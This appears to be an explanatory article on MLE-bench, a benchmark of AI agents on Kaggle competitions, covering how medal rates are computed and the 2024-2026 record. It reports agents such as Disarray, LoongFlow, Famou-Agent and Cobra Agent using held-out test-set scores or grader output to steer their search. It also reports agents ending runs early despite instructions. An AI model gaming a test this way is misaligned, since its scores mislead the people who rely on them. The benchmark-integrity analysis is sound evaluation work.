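# Kaggle medal rates of AI agents on MLE-bench

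## How a Kaggle submission becomes a medal rate

MLE-bench tests how well AI systems do machine-learning engineering, the work of preparing data, training models and running experiments. OpenAI published it on 10 October 2024. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where organisers post a dataset and a prediction problem, and contestants compete for the best score on a metric fixed in advance. Kaggle ranks the contestants on a leaderboard and gives the top finishers bronze, silver or gold medals. MLE-bench's main measure is the medal rate, the percentage of competition attempts whose submission reaches at least the bronze threshold. It appears as "Any Medal" on the benchmark's own leaderboard.

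Each agent graded on MLE-bench consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that prompts the model, runs its code, stores the results and decides what to try next. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested three scaffolds. AIDE is built for Kaggle and searches through a tree of candidate solutions, while MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose programs that let the model call tools. The best agent in the paper, OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts.

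Chan and colleagues argue that agents able to improve their own training code could advance frontier models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than anyone learns to secure and control those models. OpenAI built MLE-bench mainly because of this concern. They offered it as one measure of model autonomy under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities.

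### Choosing and rebuilding the competitions

The selection started from 5,673 completed competitions. Chan and colleagues first dropped the Community Competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, leaving 586. They screened those by hand, kept 75, and set aside seven more for developing agents. At least two engineers checked each of the 75. A competition had to require skills that matter in current machine learning, have a description clear enough to work from without the discussion forum, and use a metric that could be computed on a local machine. The engineers also avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle, such as the MNIST collection of handwritten digits.

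MLE-bench sorts its 75 competitions into three tiers by the estimated time an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The Low tier has 22 competitions at under two hours, the Medium tier has 38 at two to ten hours, and the High tier has 15 at more than ten hours. These estimates do not measure how long a medal takes, because a sensible solution may fall well short of one. The Low tier is also used as a smaller test called MLE-bench Lite, which has 158 GB of data compared with 3.3 TB for the full set.

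Kaggle often keeps a competition's test labels secret even after the contest ends, which complicates rebuilding it offline. Where the labels were public, Chan and colleagues used the original test set. Otherwise they made a new one from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and hid those labels from the agent. They used this new set only to grade the final submission. They confirmed that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on the original test set and the new one.

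The one-tenth split is a default, and some competitions needed a different one. The New York taxi-fare competition has 55 million training rows, but its original test set had only 9,914, so the engineers kept the test set at that size. A competition on reading ink in ancient scrolls came with three training samples, one of which became the whole test set. A score on a single sample is an unreliable substitute for a score in the original contest, but such cases are rare among the 75 competitions.

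MLE-bench grades submissions locally, using scoring code that Chan and colleagues rewrote from each competition's published description. It compares each score with a snapshot of the human leaderboard taken between May and August 2024. Kaggle competitions can have a public leaderboard, which contestants see while they work, and a private one, which determines the final ranking. MLE-bench uses the private one because people sometimes tune their entries to the public scores.

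### The standard run

In the standard run, an agent gets 24 hours for each competition on a machine with 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. One pass over all 75 competitions therefore takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. Each independent pass is called a seed, and the standard is at least three seeds. Developers may use a different set-up, but Chan and colleagues ask those who do to report the model, scaffold, hardware, running time and internet access.

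The agent must submit a CSV file of predictions from a model that it trained or ran for the competition. It may not write the predictions by hand from memory or look at other people's solutions. Two tools help check for violations. One uses a language model to search the agent's logs for them, and the other compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition and flags any similarity above 60%. The log checker flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written by hand, but human reviewers found that all of these flags were false positives. Neither tool can detect contamination, where the model's training data included the competition or its solutions.

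During the run, the agent can send its submission file to a validation server as often as it likes. The server confirms that the file is valid or returns an error message, but gives no score. Under MLE-bench's rules, the agent gets no feedback from the held-out test set while it works, so it has to set aside part of its training data to measure its progress. Human contestants had more feedback, since Kaggle often lets them submit up to five times a day and see a public score each time.

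### Medal thresholds

The threshold for a medal depends on how many teams entered the original competition. MLE-bench applies Kaggle's thresholds to all 75 competitions, including some where Kaggle awarded no medals.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Best 40% | Best 20% | Best 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Best 40% | Best 20% | First 10 places |
| 250 to 999 | First 100 places | First 50 places | First 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |
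| 1,000 or more | Best 10% | Best 5% | First 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |

The extra 0.2% for gold adds one place for every 500 teams. In a competition with 2,000 teams, the last bronze goes to rank 200, the last silver to rank 100 and the last gold to rank 14. An agent whose score would have placed it 200th counts as a success, while one that would have placed 201st counts as a failure, the same as an agent that never produced a valid file.

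### From three runs to one figure

An agent from Huawei shows how the arithmetic goes. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports three runs that won medals on 54, 53 and 51 of the 75 tasks, which is 72.0%, 70.7% and 68.0%. The mean is 70.2%. The standard deviation of the three figures is 2.04 points, and dividing by the square root of three gives a standard error of 1.18, so the published result reads 70.22 ± 1.18%. (The agent had up to two GPUs, so this was not the standard hardware.)

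A medal on one task adds 1.33 percentage points to the medal rate of a single run and 0.44 points to the mean of three runs. Every task has the same weight, so larger tiers affect the overall rate more. ScienceFlow won medals on 80.3% of Low-tier tasks, 74.6% of Medium and 44.4% of High, and the Medium tier contains just over half of the tasks behind its overall rate of 70.2%. These rates are averages over runs. The share of tasks on which at least one of the three runs won a medal is a different measure, pass@k, and can only be equal or higher.

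The "±" is one standard error from three runs, though readers often take it for an ordinary margin of error. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 4.3 standard errors either way, or roughly five percentage points for ScienceFlow. That interval covers only the variation between runs on these same 75 tasks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty in a test score. One is the choice of questions, treated as a random draw from a larger pool. The other is the variation in a model's results when it answers the same questions again. For a single run with pass-or-fail tasks, their combined standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. This is 5.3 points for a score of 70% on 75 tasks. Running more seeds reduces only the second source of uncertainty. Based on the spread of ScienceFlow's three runs, averaging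 them lowers the combined standard error to about 5.0 points, which is still about four times the printed error.

ScienceFlow's comparison table lists another agent, AIBuildAI, at 46.67 ± 0.00% on the High tier. Each of its three runs won medals on seven of the 15 tasks, so the standard error is zero, even though the agent's ability on hard competitions isn't known exactly.

The importance of the larger error depends on the question. Five points is a rough guide to how far the rate might move on another 75 competitions of the same kind. It is rough because Miller's method assumes that tasks are drawn at random, and OpenAI's engineers picked these by hand. If two agents have attempted the same 75 competitions, part of the uncertainty cancels when they are compared, because both tend to do badly on the same tasks. Miller therefore recommends comparing them task by task, which requires results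 for each task as well as the overall medal rate.

### What the bronze line leaves out

Medals turn a continuous score into a yes-or-no result, and in some competitions the cutoff is oddly placed. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which contestants had to spot cacti in aerial photographs. The metric is the area under the ROC curve, which reaches 1.0 when the program ranks every picture with a cactus above every picture without one. Of 1,221 teams, 150 scored a perfect 1.0. Bronze goes to the top tenth, about 122 teams, so only a perfect score earns a medal, and a score of 0.99996 earns none even though it beats nearly 88% of teams.

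In other competitions, a medal is easy to win. A competition on detecting insults in online comments had only 50 teams, so 20th place is enough for bronze and fifth for gold. Ko and colleagues looked at 306 submissions from six versions of an agent on 17 Lite tasks, and 17 of the 18 submissions on the insult-detection task won gold. On nine of the 17 tasks, no submission won a medal, though the versions still performed differently. On one of these, a leaf-classification task, their average standing ranged from the 18th percentile to the 48th, but every version had a medal rate of zero.

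The alternative is to report the percentile. In *AIRA2*, a paper on a research agent from Meta, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) define it as (N − R)/(N − 1) × 100, where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's rank. In the competition with 2,000 teams, an agent that falls from rank 200 to rank 201 loses its medal, but its percentile drops by only 0.05 points. The researchers prefer this measure because it is continuous, it reflects the whole range of results, and small chance differences near a medal line no longer have a large effect on the total.

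The choice can change which agent ranks higher. Two of the agent versions that Ko and colleagues tested differ in how they handle several candidate programs. In "Pairwise", a language model compares the programs two at a time until one is left, while "Fusion" writes a new program that combines them.

| Agent version | Attempts with a medal | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Base AIDE | 11 of 51 | 36.9 |
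| Pairwise | 14 of 51 | 42.8 |
| Fusion | 11 of 51 | 47.2 |

Pairwise wins more medals than Fusion, but Fusion has the higher average percentile because its submissions that win no gold average about the 46th percentile, compared with the 36th for Pairwise. Fusion ties with the plain AIDE scaffold on medals but scores ten percentile points higher. It also failed to produce a valid file only twice, compared with 11 times for plain AIDE.

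The comparison shows that the same submissions can yield opposite rankings, but I would not read it as proof that Fusion is the better agent. The runs lasted eight hours and used a small model, and the medal gap between Pairwise and Fusion is three attempts. In a later set of 12-hour runs by Ko and colleagues, the two had nearly equal percentiles, 47.1 and 47.5.

Percentiles can also mislead, because a small gain in accuracy looks large where human scores are close together. On a task of converting written English into its spoken form, an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th.

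There is also evidence that medals can tell leading agents apart, even though the bronze line is crude. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs of 27 agents on 74 of the tasks. Medals separated the top ten agents into four statistically distinct groups. A continuous score, set to 0 at the median human submission and 1 at the gold threshold and capped at 3, separated them into only three, because a few extreme values on Kaggle's metrics blurred the differences. This result counts against averaging raw scores more than against using percentiles, which are bounded.

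### The comparison with people

Chan and colleagues chose the medal rate partly because it sets a standard that few people have met. When they checked in October 2024, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. An agent with a medal rate of 70% wins about 53 medals in a single run, which can make it seem close to matching them.

The two tallies measure different things. Those nine people earned their medals over years, in competitions they chose to enter, against rivals who were improving their own entries at the same time. An agent is compared with a frozen leaderboard and has newer tools than many of the people on it, since some competitions date from 2013, long before today's pretrained models. Other differences favour the humans, who often had weeks or months for a competition, while the agent has a day, and who could see public scores along the way. These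 differences, along with the rebuilt test sets, help explain why Chan and colleagues call comparisons with the human baselines "not apples-to-apples" in their slides for the ICLR 2025 conference.

A medal on MLE-bench means only that the agent's submission, scored on a reconstructed test set, matched or beat a cut-off reached by somewhere between the top 10% and the top 40% of past entrants. There is no human medal rate to compare with the agent's. A person's medal count leaves out the competitions they entered without winning a medal, and Chan and colleagues took their baselines from the leaderboards rather than having people attempt all 75 competitions with one day for each.

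## The record from 2024 to 2026 and which results can be compared

For agents given 24 hours per competition, the best medal rate across all 75 rose from about 17% in October 2024 to about 71% in May 2026. It had not risen further by November 2026, although an agent given 48 hours reached 76% that month. These figures exclude Disarray, an agent that scored 77.8% in February 2026 using information from the held-out test set.

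Until early 2026, most results came from OpenAI's leaderboard, where developers submit grading reports for their runs. The latest results come from papers. *AIBuildAI-2* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that consults a store of about 1,000 documents on building AI models. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps a list of the problems holding back its score and tests that list with experiments. The table gives the main steps in the record at 24 hours, with medal rates in percent.

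| Date | Agent | Language model | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| Oct 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 43.6 |
| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 |
| Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.3 | 58.8 | 40.0 | 61.3 |
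| May 2026 | AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.8 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 70.7 |
| Aug 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 80.3 | 74.6 | 44.4 | 70.2 |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | – | 70.7 |

The first row gives the leaderboard's figure for the agent that scored 16.9% in Chan and colleagues' paper. ScienceFlow's developers presented their 70.2% as 4.9 points above the best earlier result, but their comparison omits AIBuildAI-2, which had reached 70.7% in May.

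The last three agents are effectively tied. The gap between 70.2% and 70.7% is about a third of one competition, and Pro² Agent had only one run at each time limit. Zhang and colleagues report AIBuildAI-2's tier rates without standard errors. Those rates equal exactly 18 of 22, 28 of 38 and 7 of 15 competitions, as a single run would produce.

### How fast the rate rose

Between October 2024 and January 2026, the best 24-hour rate rose by 44.2 points, or nearly three points a month. Over the next ten months it rose by 9.4 points, or about 0.9 a month. All of that later rise came by the end of May, at about two points a month, and the record then did not change for almost six months.

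Some slowing is expected because medal rates cannot exceed 100%. Log-odds remove this effect because they have no upper limit. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), the number of medals won for each one missed.

| Date | Medal rate | Medals won per medal missed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 17.1% | 0.21 | −1.58 |
| January 2026 | 61.3% | 1.58 | 0.46 |
| November 2026 | 70.7% | 2.41 | 0.88 |

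The log-odds rose by 0.136 a month in the first period and 0.042 a month in the second. Progress slowed to a little under a third of its earlier pace on both scales, so the ceiling at 100% does not explain the slowdown. The best 12-hour results followed a similar path, rising from 36.4% in September 2025 to 61.3% in February 2026 and 65.3% in June. The June result was still the highest 12-hour result in Chen and colleagues' comparison in November.

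A likely reason for the lack of improvement since May is that the strongest models are missing from the record. The same comparison contains no full-set result with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT 5.6. Chen and colleagues do quote these models' scores on PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can turn raw language models into useful ones by further training. Fable 5 scored 41.8 there, compared with 28.6 for Opus 4.7, the model in AIBuildAI-2, and 22.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the supervising model in Pro² Agent. Given such a large gap on a related task, the flat results on MLE-bench are weak evidence of a limit on what AI can do.

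The number of attempts may also affect the record. The record is the highest score any team has published, so it tends to rise faster when more teams take part. OpenAI stopped accepting new leaderboard entries in April 2026, which gave teams one less reason to pay for three runs over 75 competitions.

### Where the gains came from

Since January 2026, most of the improvement has come from the Medium tier. AIBuildAI-2 beat PiEvolve by 9.3 points overall. When each tier is weighted by its number of competitions, 7.6 of those points came from Medium, 1.3 from High and 0.4 from Low.

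The medal rate on the High tier rose from 11.7% to 42.2% between October 2024 and December 2025, but the record-setting agents since then have stayed between 40% and 47%, or six to seven competitions out of 15. The rate on the Low tier has also levelled off in the full-set runs, at 80% to 82%. Pro² Agent's full-set results have no breakdown by tier, so it is unclear whether its extra medals at 48 hours came from the High tier.

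In three runs, ScienceFlow never won a medal on 21 of the 75 competitions, of which four are in the Low tier, nine in Medium and eight in High. The High failures include detecting breast cancer in mammograms, finding fractures in neck scans, spotting aircraft contrails in satellite images, reading ink in ancient scrolls and translating drawings of molecules into text. It also failed to win a medal on some tasks that look much easier, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting New York taxi fares, both in the Low tier.

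Some of these failures can be overcome. Pro² Agent won bronze on the molecule task by cropping the images, raising their resolution and rejecting chemically impossible outputs. It failed on the mammograms, where the cancers can occupy less than 0.1% of an image. Higher resolution helped, but training became unstable when the agent tried a larger model, and its attempt to fix this ran past a four-hour limit on single experiments. Chen and colleagues attribute that failure to limited computing resources, which would also help explain why medal rates in the High tier have changed so little under a fixed time limit.

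### Disarray, LoongFlow and the paused leaderboard

Disarray joined the leaderboard in February 2026 with 77.78 ± 0.44%, more than 16 points above PiEvolve. It combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its developers disclosed that it used test-set feedback, and the leaderboard listed the entry under "Known Leakage". The developers supplied grading reports but no source code, so outsiders can't tell what feedback the agent received or how often.

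Disarray's medal rates were 90.9% on Low, 72.8% on Medium and 71.1% on High. Other agents have since passed its Medium rate, and Pro² Agent came close to Disarray's Low rate, averaging 89.4% over three separate runs on MLE-bench Lite. Disarray's High rate is still far above 46.7%, the best rate among the other agents. This gap could be due to test-set feedback or to the combination of four models, and only a run without the feedback could separate the two effects.

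LoongFlow, an open-source agent, scored 62.7% the same month. hundredwz (2026) submitted the result to the benchmark's GitHub repository in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. Another user, AtrixTang, objected that LoongFlow graded each candidate program against the test answers and used the scores to decide which ones to develop further. Over many rounds, such a search can overfit to the test set. AtrixTang asked for a separate leaderboard for these agents.

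Joe Needham, who maintains the benchmark, accepted the entry on 20 February and noted that developers don't have to publish their code or full methods. By late March, OpenAI had moved LoongFlow and Disarray to a table of additional submissions. LoongFlow's score was close to those of other agents at the time, so a normal-looking score does not rule out test-set feedback.

The argument continued in March despite the separate table, when a GitHub user pointed to code in Famou-Agent's public repository that used test scores to guide its search on the insult-detection task. Famou-Agent's developers had said that it learned only from validation data, and OpenAI kept it on the main leaderboard. Dropping Famou-Agent from the series above would not change the slopes, which depend only on their end points.

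A similar dispute held up the entry for Cobra Agent, a Dalpha product that would have taken first place on the main leaderboard. BenMyoung said in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* that the agent chose its submissions by cross-validation, or testing on held-back parts of the training data. Other users found that its validity check ran the full grading command, whose output includes the score and medal thresholds. BenMyoung replied that the program discarded this output and showed the agent only whether the file was valid, but the code that would confirm this is private.

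Cobra Agent also won medals on AI4Code, a competition to restore the order of cells in a programming notebook. It scored 0.855 to 0.861, above the bronze threshold of 0.853. No other agent had passed 0.836. One user noticed that the published code shared six design choices with the winning Kaggle solution, and suggested that the language model might have learned them from public Kaggle material.

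OpenAI then paused submissions. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) referred in May to a 24 April note announcing the pause. On 25 April, BenMyoung thanked the maintainers for the update and promised to revise the Cobra Agent entry once they published new criteria. warlockee's submission also states that the scaffold passes no test-set signals to the agent during a run. Like the "Known Leakage" mark, which depended on developers admitting to a problem, this disclosure relies on the developers' word.

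### The faulty competitions

OpenAI lists known faults in 11 of the 75 competitions. The table shows them alongside ScienceFlow's results, where "yes" means a medal in at least one of three runs.

| Competition | Tier | Fault | ScienceFlow medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Acts of Pizza | Low | A data field reveals the answer | Yes |
| Gesture recognition | Medium | Test files contain the labels | Yes |
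| Kidney segmentation | Medium | Image files come with revealing data | Yes |
| Smartphone positioning | High | Log files reveal the answer | No |
| Tabular Playground, December 2021 | Low | Crowded leaderboard | Yes |
| Tabular Playground, May 2022 | Low | Crowded leaderboard | No |
| Toxic comments | Low | Crowded leaderboard | Yes |
| Speech commands | Medium | Wrong range of test labels, speakers shared with training data | Yes, on a corrected version |
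| Neutrino detection | Medium | Files fail their integrity check | No |
| Catheter placement | Low | Example submission lacks columns | No |
| Molecular coupling | Medium | Test molecules missing from a data file | No |

The first four tasks leak answers. An agent that exploited all four leaks, and would otherwise have won none of those medals, would raise its medal rate by 5.3 points. ScienceFlow's scores suggest a much smaller gain. It averaged 0.77 on the pizza task, where the leaked field makes a perfect 1.0 easy, and had an error of 0.22 on the gesture task, where the leaked labels would allow zero. Its kidney score of 0.97 is high enough that it could have come from the leak, so at most 1.3 points are in doubt.

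On a crowded leaderboard, the top score and the median are very close. In the May 2022 tabular competition, a team needed a score of 0.998 to place 12th out of 1,152. ScienceFlow averaged 0.988 and won no medal, though it earned one within about 25 minutes in the December 2021 competition.

Errors in preparing a competition's data can raise or lower the medal rate. A missing data file makes a competition harder, while having the same speakers in the training and test data makes one easier. ScienceFlow won no medal on three of the four affected competitions, and it won its medal on the fourth using a corrected set-up that the older leaderboard entries didn't use. That medal could account for up to 1.3 points of its lead over them.

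OpenAI postponed the repairs because they would have invalidated existing results. It promised to release the repairs together as version 2, with a leaderboard column to tell the versions apart. Papers from November 2026 still use the original benchmark. Chen and colleagues compare agents on the original 75 competitions, and *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) includes the pizza task with its data unmodified, although OpenAI recommends dropping it in its list of faults.

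### Checking a new result

Six checks, in this order, decide whether a new score belongs in the series.

1. Full set or Lite. Pro² Agent's 89.4% on Lite corresponds to 70.7% on the full set at the same time limit. *MLExpert* (2026) reports mainly Lite results, and *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* uses only ten competitions, six from Low and four from Medium. The list of tasks is worth reading too. warlockee claims 20 medals out of 22 on Lite for the agent Orze, but the list replaces the taxi-fare competition with Spaceship Titanic, which is not in Lite. On the official list, the same run would have 19 medals, or 86.4%.

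2. Number of seeds. Orze and Pro² Agent's full-set scores have one run per setting, while the leaderboard standard is three. PiEvolve's runs were incomplete, and its 61.3% counts the missing attempts as failures, so it may be too low. Runs also need to be independent. ScienceFlow's shared no information with each other, whereas AIBuildAI-2 is designed to save lessons from each finished run for later ones. Its runs would be independent only if the developers reset that store each time.

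3. Hours. Leaderboard entries range from 12 to 36 hours per competition. Pro² Agent's 76.0% at 48 hours therefore needs its own line, and so do MLExpert's 12-hour scores.

4. Hardware. None of the entries in Chen and colleagues' comparison lists the A10 processor of the standard run. They range from one older V100 to two H100s, which are far faster, so equal hours can hide very different amounts of computing. ScienceFlow's rate falls to 63.6% if its developers count only the medals it won with one processor.

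5. Source of the score. A leaderboard entry normally comes with grading reports for each competition. A score from a paper may have no such files behind it, and every result above 70% in the series comes from a paper. Developers also choose which rivals to list, as ScienceFlow's claim to the record shows.

6. Test-set feedback. This can enter through the developers as well as through the agent. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), a study on Lite, the developers saw test grades between rounds of work and changed the system in response. The study also counts the best medal recorded for each task, and it says plainly that the total does not estimate how a fixed agent would do in one attempt. A clean result needs a separate validation score to guide the search. Pro² Agent's molecule run has one: its error was 1.73 on validation data and 1.89 on the hidden test.

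## What raised the rate: model, scaffold, attempts, time and hardware

Better language models, better scaffolds and longer runs all raised the medal rate. No experiment measures how much each contributed to the rise from 17% to 71%, because most record-setting agents combined several of these changes. Comparing results that share a model or a scaffold gives rough estimates of each effect, and a few controlled experiments give firmer ones.

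### How AIDE searches for a solution

AIDE, the scaffold behind the 2024 record, treats a competition as a search for the best program. It works in a loop:

1. The language model reads the task and drafts a complete program that trains a predictor, tests it on held-back training data and writes a submission file.
2. AIDE runs the program and records its validation score or error message.
3. If the program crashed, AIDE asks the model to debug it. If it ran, AIDE asks for an improvement or a fresh draft.
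4. Each new version becomes a node in a tree, linked to the version it came from. The validation scores guide which version AIDE develops next.
5. At the end, AIDE submits the version with the best validation score.

Chan and colleagues ran this loop for 24 hours or 500 nodes, whichever came first. MLAB and OpenHands let the model end its own run, and it often did so early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full day. MLAB also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window (the text it can process at once).

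With GPT-4o, MLAB won medals in 0.8% of attempts, OpenHands in 4.4% and AIDE in 8.7%. All three produced a valid submission about half the time, so AIDE's advantage came mainly from better solutions. About 16% of AIDE's valid submissions won medals, compared with 8% for OpenHands and 2% for MLAB.

Agents in all three scaffolds, including AIDE, planned badly around time and memory, and some runs ended early because a command overloaded the machine. AIDE also chose its best version unreliably. When Chan and colleagues graded its current choice every hour, the number of medals sometimes fell.

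### What later scaffolds added

Later developers changed how agents search, what they remember and where they get ideas. Chen and colleagues describe several examples. AIRA-dojo separates the search policy, which picks the version to work on, from the operators, which draft, debug or improve it, so researchers can compare search policies without changing anything else. MLE-STAR searches the web for suitable methods before writing its first program, then tests which parts of the program matter most. MARS plans around its computing budget and keeps lessons from comparing earlier versions.

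ScienceFlow, the Huawei agent, saves its whole workspace whenever a program produces a result. The snapshot includes code, trained models, intermediate files and the validation score. When the model stops calling tools or its context window is nearly full, it chooses whether to continue from the current workspace or restore an earlier one, and whether to extend the current approach or try another. A separate controller decides when each job may use a GPU and stops jobs that seem unlikely to produce anything useful in the time left.

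In one competition, the task was to distinguish icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. In a run that *ScienceFlow* traces, the validation error started at 0.1100. When more work on neural networks stopped helping, the agent restored an earlier workspace and trained decision-tree models on features the networks had computed. The error eventually fell to 0.0597, and the run won a medal.

The developers tested the two mechanisms by removing each in turn on MLE-bench Lite. The full agent's medal rate was 80.3%, compared with 66.7% without the restore-and-redirect step and 69.7% without the job controller, losses of about three and two competitions out of 22. Neither reduced version won any more medals after the first 12 hours. A competition counted as a medal as soon as any result reached medal level, which could inflate all three rates, but the full agent's rate matches its ordinary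 Lite rate.

Pro² Agent's list of the problems holding back its score also records possible solutions to each one, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each solution. The agent works in three stages:

1. It examines the data and the computing limits, searches for relevant methods, and builds a first solution.
2. It tests one change at a time. If the score improves by the target amount, the agent keeps the change and raises its confidence in that solution. Otherwise it undoes the change and lowers its confidence.
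3. It tunes settings such as the learning rate and combines models, leaving the basic design alone.

In the second stage, the agent ranks each possible change by its confidence divided by one plus the number of earlier attempts at the same problem. A solution with confidence 0.8 has priority 0.8 if the problem is untried, but after one attempt, another solution with the same confidence has priority 0.4. The agent would then first try an idea with confidence 0.5 for an untried problem.

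Chen and colleagues tested simpler versions on Lite with the same models and computing budget. The table gives medal rates in percent.

| Version | First solution | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No problem list | 10.6 | 56.1 |
| Problem list without supporting evidence | 47.0 | 77.3 |
| Evidence-based list, never updated | 56.1 | 83.3 |
| Full Pro² Agent | 57.6 | 89.4 |

Most of the gain came from having a problem list. Updating the list barely affected the first solution but added six points by the end. However, the version without a list is a weak baseline. Its 56.1% is below the 62.1% that Famou-Agent reached on Lite with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a problem list would probably add less to a strong conventional scaffold.

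Looking up methods also helped by itself. In a related test, 12.1% of a plain coding loop's first solutions won medals, compared with 28.8% when it searched for methods beforehand.

### Comparing scaffolds and models

The table shows full-set results in which either the model or the scaffold stayed the same. Most are leaderboard entries that *ScienceFlow* also lists.

| Held fixed | What changed | Medal rate (%) | Other differences |
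|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MLAB to OpenHands to AIDE | 0.8, 4.4, 8.7 | 3, 3 and 36 runs |
| o1-preview | AIDE to R&D-Agent | 17.1, 22.4 | Different teams, seven months apart |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 | 43.6, 59.6 | 11 weeks apart |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview to o3 with GPT-4.1 | 22.4, 30.2 | One model replaced by two, three months apart |
| R&D-Agent | o3 with GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 30.2, 35.1 | Time cut from 24 to 12 hours |
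| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 59.6, 64.4 | Scaffold may have changed between entries |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61.3, 65.3 | Second result comes from a later paper |

Famou-Agent gained more from a new version of its scaffold than from a newer model. The new version added 16.0 points with the same model, and the newer model then added 4.9. The first gain is also about three times as large in log-odds, so the ceiling at 100% does not explain the difference. However, the new version may have changed many things at once, and the dispute over test-set feedback in Famou-Agent's public code leaves some doubt about its scores.

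With R&D-Agent, by contrast, changing the model added more than changing the scaffold. Two model changes added 12.7 points, even though the GPT-5 run had half as much time. Replacing AIDE with R&D-Agent while keeping o1-preview added only 5.3 points, nearly all of it from the Low and High tiers. Whether the model or the scaffold adds more therefore depends on which versions one compares.

Stronger models win more medals partly because they are more reliable. With the AIDE scaffold, o1-preview produced a valid submission in 82.8% of attempts and GPT-4o in 54.9%. Of those valid submissions, 20% of o1-preview's and 16% of GPT-4o's won medals, so o1-preview's lead came more from its higher rate of valid submissions than from their quality.

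Scaffolds still made a difference in 2026. Five agents built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each with 24 hours per competition, had medal rates between 50.7% and 64.4%. Their hardware also differed, and two of them used GPT-5 models for some components.

*MLExpert* offers a cleaner comparison, though only on Lite. It ran ten models in one scaffold, each with 12 hours and one H200 GPU. The medal rate ranged from 37.9% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, to 77.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested nine of the models in a general-purpose coding tool, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The switch changed the medal rate by six points on average, raising it for three models, lowering it for five and leaving one unchanged.

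In that experiment, the model mattered much more than the scaffold. Both kinds of scaffold let the model decide what to do next, so the result does not cover programs like AIDE that control the search themselves. It does suggest that specialised scaffolds have lost much of the advantage they had in 2024, when AIDE won about twice as many medals as OpenHands.

The same developers also showed how much training can add without a larger model. They started with the small Qwen model and kept the scaffold fixed:

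| Training stage | Medal rate on Lite (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9 |
| Examples of general coding and tool use | 47.0 |
| Examples of machine-learning and scientific experiments | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on machine-learning tasks | 72.7 |

The example experiments came from stronger models. In the last stage, the model received a reward after each experiment, from −1 for a crash it caused to about 2 for a gold medal. Two methods that are more common rewarded only the result of a whole run, and they left the model slightly worse than before this stage, at 56.1% and 60.6%.

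The developers excluded MLE-bench competitions from the training data, but much of the training used other Kaggle competitions, so the model had far more practice at this kind of task than a general-purpose model. The gain did carry over to Claude Code, where the trained model reached 69.7% and the original 42.4%.

Li, Murtadha and colleagues compared two agents on the same pool of H100 GPUs in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (2026). Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 won medals in 55 of the 75 competitions, or 73.3%. Their own scaffold, Praxist, used the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Pro and won medals in 60, or 80.0%. Praxist runs groups of agents in successive rounds and passes tested findings from each round to the next.

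This comparison can't show which scaffold is better, because the models differ too. Praxist's developers also chose its best attempt at each competition using the official grader's scores on the held-out test set. Claude Code had no accepted score on five competitions after a check for cheating. Of the 70 competitions where both have scores, Claude Code did better on 36 and Praxist on 33, with one tie. Neither result belongs in the 24-hour series, since five competitions had a 36-hour limit.

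### More attempts

An agent that fails once may succeed on another try. Chan and colleagues measure this with pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts wins a medal. For a competition with n recorded attempts, of which c won medals, the formula is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the record all failed. The reported figure is the average over all competitions.

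Suppose an agent won medals in four of 16 attempts at one competition. The chance of a medal from one attempt is 4/16, or 25%. The 16 attempts form 120 possible pairs, and 66 of them contain only failures, so the chance of at least one medal from two attempts (pass@2) is 1 − 66/120, or 45%.

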